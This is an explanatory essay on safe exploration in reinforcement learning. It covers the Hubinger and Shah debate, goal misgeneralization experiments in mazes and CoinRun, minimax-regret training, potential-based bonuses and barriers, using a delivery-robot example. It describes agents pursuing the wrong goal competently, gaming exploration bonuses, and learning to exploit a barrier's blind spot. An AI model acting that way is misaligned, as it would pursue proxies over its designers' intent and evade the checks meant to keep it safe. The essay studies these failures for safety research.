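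### What ordinary training leaves out

Real agents fall short of the ideal partly because planning over beliefs is generally intractable, as *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't attempt it. According to Lidayan and colleagues, novelty bonuses are popular because these algorithms have no built-in way to account for the value of information, and designers add the bonuses as a rough substitute.

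The ideal also depends on the agent's initial beliefs, or *prior*, and planning perfectly from a bad prior doesn't make the agent safe. Suppose the robot is confident that a wheel slips on the landing once in 10,000 crossings, when the true rate is once in 100 and every slip causes a fall. With 500 deliveries left, crossing looks worthwhile, but the robot is more likely than not to fall within 69 crossings. It gets no clear evidence against its prior until it falls.

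Episode length also matters. If each delivery is a separate training episode, the robot loses 0.84 by trying the storeroom door and gets no credit for the later deliveries that benefit. Training therefore discourages it from trying the door, although the information would make up for the loss within five deliveries.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two kinds of exploration. In *within-episode exploration*, the policy itself gathers information that it can use before the episode ends. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its training varied the health of a powerful monster from game to game, so the agents learned to test the monster's health during each game. In *across-episode exploration*, a human-written algorithm uses methods such as random actions or novelty bonuses to make the agent try things so that later policies will be better.

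Shah introduced this distinction in reply to Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. Hubinger had argued that safe exploration becomes harder when agents learn to explore, because one policy then both explores and pursues the task. With ε-greedy exploration, a designer can check the policy and the effects of random moves separately. Shah objected that Hubinger was counting entropy and novelty bonuses as exploration the agent chooses for itself. The bonus's designers have already decided what to encourage, so the agent isn't judging what the information is worth. Hubinger accepted the distinction.

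Designers can encourage an agent to explore for the benefit of later episodes by training it over several episodes at once. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent practises on many related tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a Bayes-optimal driver on an unfamiliar track, who first brakes a few times to find out how slippery the surface is, even though this slows the first lap. In a small grid world, *VariBAD* (2019) trained an agent that came close to Bayes-optimal search. A method that acted on one randomly drawn guess at a time needed six episodes to find the goal reliably, while the Bayes-optimal agent found it reliably from the second episode.

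In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether an agent would explore when trained on reward alone, with no exploration bonus. The agent, based on a small language model, chose among three slot machines whose payout rates stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. It scored 0.04 when the payout rates changed after every episode, and −0.05 when it could remember only its last 32 tokens. Exploration therefore emerged only when the task repeated and the agent could remember earlier attempts.

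On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the agent scored 0.67 when training gave credit for later episodes and 0.41 when it didn't. In one lake examined closely, the agent spent about 9% of its early steps in holes and about 2% midway through. Falling into a hole only ended an episode, so the agent had little reason to avoid finding holes that way.

These results don't show that training can do without deliberate exploration. The finished policy explored without a bonus, but it had learned from data that Rentschler and Roberts collected by choosing actions uniformly at random, which already provided the coverage. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be thousands of random drives near stairwells, which would be acceptable only in a simulator.

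Another approach is to change how training scores the reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option for language models that search for information, in which designated exploration episodes earn nothing and training counts only the later episodes that can use what the agent found. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the best of several tries. Suppose one of two doors hides a reward of 1, and it is behind the left door three times in four. With one try, the best policy always picks the left door and earns 0.75 on average. With two tries from the same policy, the best policy picks the left door 75% of the time and earns 0.81 on average, because varying the choice makes it less likely that both tries fail.

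In small Atari-like games, this method outperformed a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. But it scores only the best try, so the others don't lower the score however bad they are. If one robot delivers its parcel and another falls down the stairs, the score is the same as if both had arrived safely. The method suits a simulator, where a failed try does no damage, but in a real building it would need a separate safety limit.

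### Exploring for the wrong goal

Even an ideal explorer gathers information for the goal it has, which may not be the goal its designers intended. Hubinger illustrates this with an agent trained on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the end, then placed in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, go to the end, or go to the arrow. Hubinger is most concerned about the last case, because the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong goal.

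An agent that has learned to look for the arrow will explore the larger maze to find it, but it has no reason to visit both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which one its designers meant. Hubinger calls the search for better ways to reach a goal *capability exploration*, and the search for evidence about whether the goal is right *objective exploration*. He argues that an agent pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to do only capability exploration. If the goal is wrong, exploring well can make the failure worse, because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong place.

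The delivery robot could have the same problem. If the office door was blue in every training building, the robot may have learned to take parcels to blue doors. In a building where the only blue door belongs to a cupboard, it will search the corridors efficiently but leave the parcel in the cupboard, and a bonus for visiting more corridors will only help it get there sooner.

Shah replies that an agent would do objective exploration if it were uncertain about its objective. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it should go to the office on the label and a 40% chance that it should go to the blue door, and both are three moves away. If it follows its best guess, it earns 4.37 on average. If it first spends one step asking a person, it earns 6.56. It should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. This is the same value-of-information reasoning as for the storeroom door, applied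 to the goal.

Hubinger doubts that this settles the matter, because designers would have to give the agent the right uncertainty and verify that the agent had it. If every training building has a blue office door, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two goals, and a robot that is 99% sure of the wrong one won't ask. He would also want the agent to be indifferent to changes in its goal and to value information that helps people correct it. He leaves open how to train such an agent.

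### Evidence from mazes and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Hubinger's idea using rewards that were correct in every training level. They trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, agents dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

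Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in it. Wider coverage of possible situations therefore helped, and the designers provided it by choosing the levels.

The experiments support Hubinger's premise but do not test his claim about exploration. The agents used feedforward networks with no memory, so they could not gather information early in an episode and use it later. The idea of a single learned goal may also be too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the maze agents and found that it pursued several goals depending on the maze, sometimes going to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

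Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have the training algorithm search for situations that reveal whether the agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose one training building in 1,000 has a blue door that isn't the office, and returns range from 0 to 1. A robot that always goes to the blue door loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this robot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training to maximize average return allows such failures whenever the situations that reveal them are rare enough.

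Their alternative adds an adversary that tries to choose training buildings where the current policy has the highest *regret*, meaning how far its return falls below the best possible in that building. The adversary would keep choosing buildings with misleading blue doors until the robot learned to go to the office. If the policy can see which building it is in, and training brings its worst-case regret within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, the robot's average return will be at most 0.01 below the best possible in any mix of buildings from the same set.

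The guarantee requires the set to include the revealing buildings and the reward to be correct in them. It also assumes an adversary that finds the worst case, although a weaker adversary only loosens the bound. In grid-world experiments, practical versions of the method were more robust than training on random levels, but some still learned the wrong goal. The algorithm tests whether the agent's goal is right, so the agent doesn't need to explore for that purpose.

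### Is a safety limit already part of the objective?

Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about what "safe exploration" means. Shah objected to using the term for agents that might deliberately deceive or harm people while exploring, because machine learning researchers use it for avoiding accidental mistakes. By that standard, ε-greedy exploration is unsafe even if the agent intends no harm.

Hubinger answered that "accident" is hard to define. To an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, but if the term means a failure by the agent's own standards, avoiding accidents is just part of being competent. He proposed defining safe exploration as making across-episode exploration less harmful to the reward the designers care about. In his view, a safety limit is usually already part of the designers' objective, but stated in a different form from the reward. Constrained training is then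 largely a way to specify the right goal, and counts as safe exploration only to the extent that it prevents harm during learning.

Shah similarly reports that Safety Gym's designers separate reward from constraints because the right trade-off is hard to express in one reward. Shah adds that Safety Gym's algorithms aim to explore better, not simply less. For example, a robot that has hit a wall once should not forget and hit it again.

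Whether a limit is "in the objective" depends on whether one means the objective of the designer, the training algorithm or the finished policy. If the designer asks for as many deliveries as possible with at most one fall per thousand, the limit is part of the designer's objective. The training algorithm turns it into a changing weight on falls. The finished policy may contain neither the limit nor the weight, only a tendency to avoid whatever looked like a landing in training.

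One of Safety Gym's developers questioned the distinction between the two kinds of exploration, predicting that the boundaries between episodes would weaken and eventually become obsolete. The OpenAI agents had already blurred those boundaries by leaving messages for later agents.

### How added terms go wrong

A coverage bonus is a proxy for useful information, and an agent can pursue the bonus even when doing so interferes with the task. Suppose each delivery is a separate episode and the robot earns a small bonus for entering a place it has never seen. After handing over the parcel, it earns nothing by going to the charging dock, but it earns the bonus by driving back to the landing and over the edge, because it has never seen the bottom of the stairwell.

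Lidayan and colleagues observed similar failures in small experiments. In MountainCar, they gave the car a bonus for its distance from the bottom of the valley. This helped at first, but the car then learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. In another test, one of 100 levers gave a reward. An agent with a bonus for varied choices kept switching between the right lever and useless ones. A bonus for predictability can instead lead an agent to stare at a blank wall.

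They also give a remedy. The designer chooses a measure φ of how useful the agent's history is, called a *potential*, and pays at each step

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

Each bonus cancels part of the next, so the discounted total depends only on the starting potential and a remainder that normally vanishes. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus preserves the best way of learning in every problem if and only if it has this form. For ordinary training, they also prove that the final policy stays close to optimal if the potential never falls and has an upper limit.

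For the robot, φ could be the number of the seven original places it has seen since training began. With γ = 0.9, entering a new place gives 0.9 more reward than entering a familiar one. Once the robot has seen all seven, it loses 0.7 per step whatever it does, so the bonus no longer affects its choices. In the lever experiment, a potential of this type led the agent to try more levers and still settle on the right one. But the guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training. During training, the robot still gets extra reward for its first visit to the bottom of the stairwell, which is one of the seven places.

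Safety terms fail differently, because a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty for violations. When a parcel is worth 10, keeping the robot in the corridors takes a penalty of 73 per fall, so a penalty of 100 is enough. If urgent parcels are worth 20, the threshold rises to 146 and the robot starts leaving the corridors. An adjustable weight corrects this during training, but not once the policy has stopped learning.

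An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct cost. If every dangerous landing in training has yellow tape, the robot may learn to avoid tape and drive past an unmarked drop. Langosco and colleagues found a similar confusion with a reward. When agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they usually chose the gem. Their experiments had no safety cost, but the mechanism is not specific to rewards for reaching things.

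### Three places to put each demand

A designer can put coverage and safety in the agent's objective, in the training algorithm, or in a barrier outside the agent. The objective is the set of rewards and costs that the policy learns to trade off. The training algorithm determines what experience the agent gets and when to restrict it. A barrier is anything that limits the agent's actions regardless of what it has learned, such as a railing or a shield.

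| Demand and place | What someone must know | Possible guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the objective | Which observations count as new or useful | A suitable potential leaves the final policy close to optimal | The robot enters the stairwell because it is new |
| Coverage in the training algorithm | Which buildings the robot might face | An ideal adversary keeps regret low in all of them | The set omits the building that matters |
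| Coverage through a barrier | Which areas are safe to open | None, since open doors don't make the robot go through them | One wrongly locked door hides a wing |
| Safety in the objective | What counts as harm, and its price or limit | The best policy for the stated problem is safe enough | The robot falls while learning, or learns to avoid the wrong thing |
| Safety in the training algorithm | A safe starting policy and how quickly danger changes | Expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability | The landing is more slippery than the assumptions allow |
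| Safety through a barrier | Every way the robot could fall | No falls from the first delivery, if the model is complete | Someone mops a floor that the model treats as dry |

Coverage fits best in the training algorithm, because the designer usually wants it only while the robot is learning. The algorithm can stop choosing unusual buildings or random actions when training ends, whereas a policy that has learned to seek novelty for its own sake may keep doing so when delivering real parcels. But a robot that must keep adapting after deployment needs to explore, and training over long series of deliveries can teach it when exploring is worthwhile.

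Careful training isn't enough to keep a robot safe if it later faces new conditions. A barrier works for as long as someone maintains it, whatever the robot has learned. But a barrier can block only the dangers its designer foresaw, while a robot that has learned to avoid harm might recognise a new danger.

A cost in the agent's objective and a barrier outside it can also support each other. Suppose the barrier fails to stop one in 1,000 of the robot's attempts to cross the landing, and one crossing in 100 ends in a fall. If the robot tries to cross on every delivery, it will fall once in 100,000 deliveries on average. If training with the cost has reduced its attempts to one in 100 deliveries, it will fall once in ten million.

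That calculation assumes that the barrier fails at random. If the barrier always fails when the landing is dark, a robot with no penalty for falling can earn more reward by waiting for darkness, and training will reinforce the habit. A large enough penalty for falls removes this incentive. But if the robot and the barrier both detect the edge by its yellow tape, neither will detect it where a strip of tape is missing.
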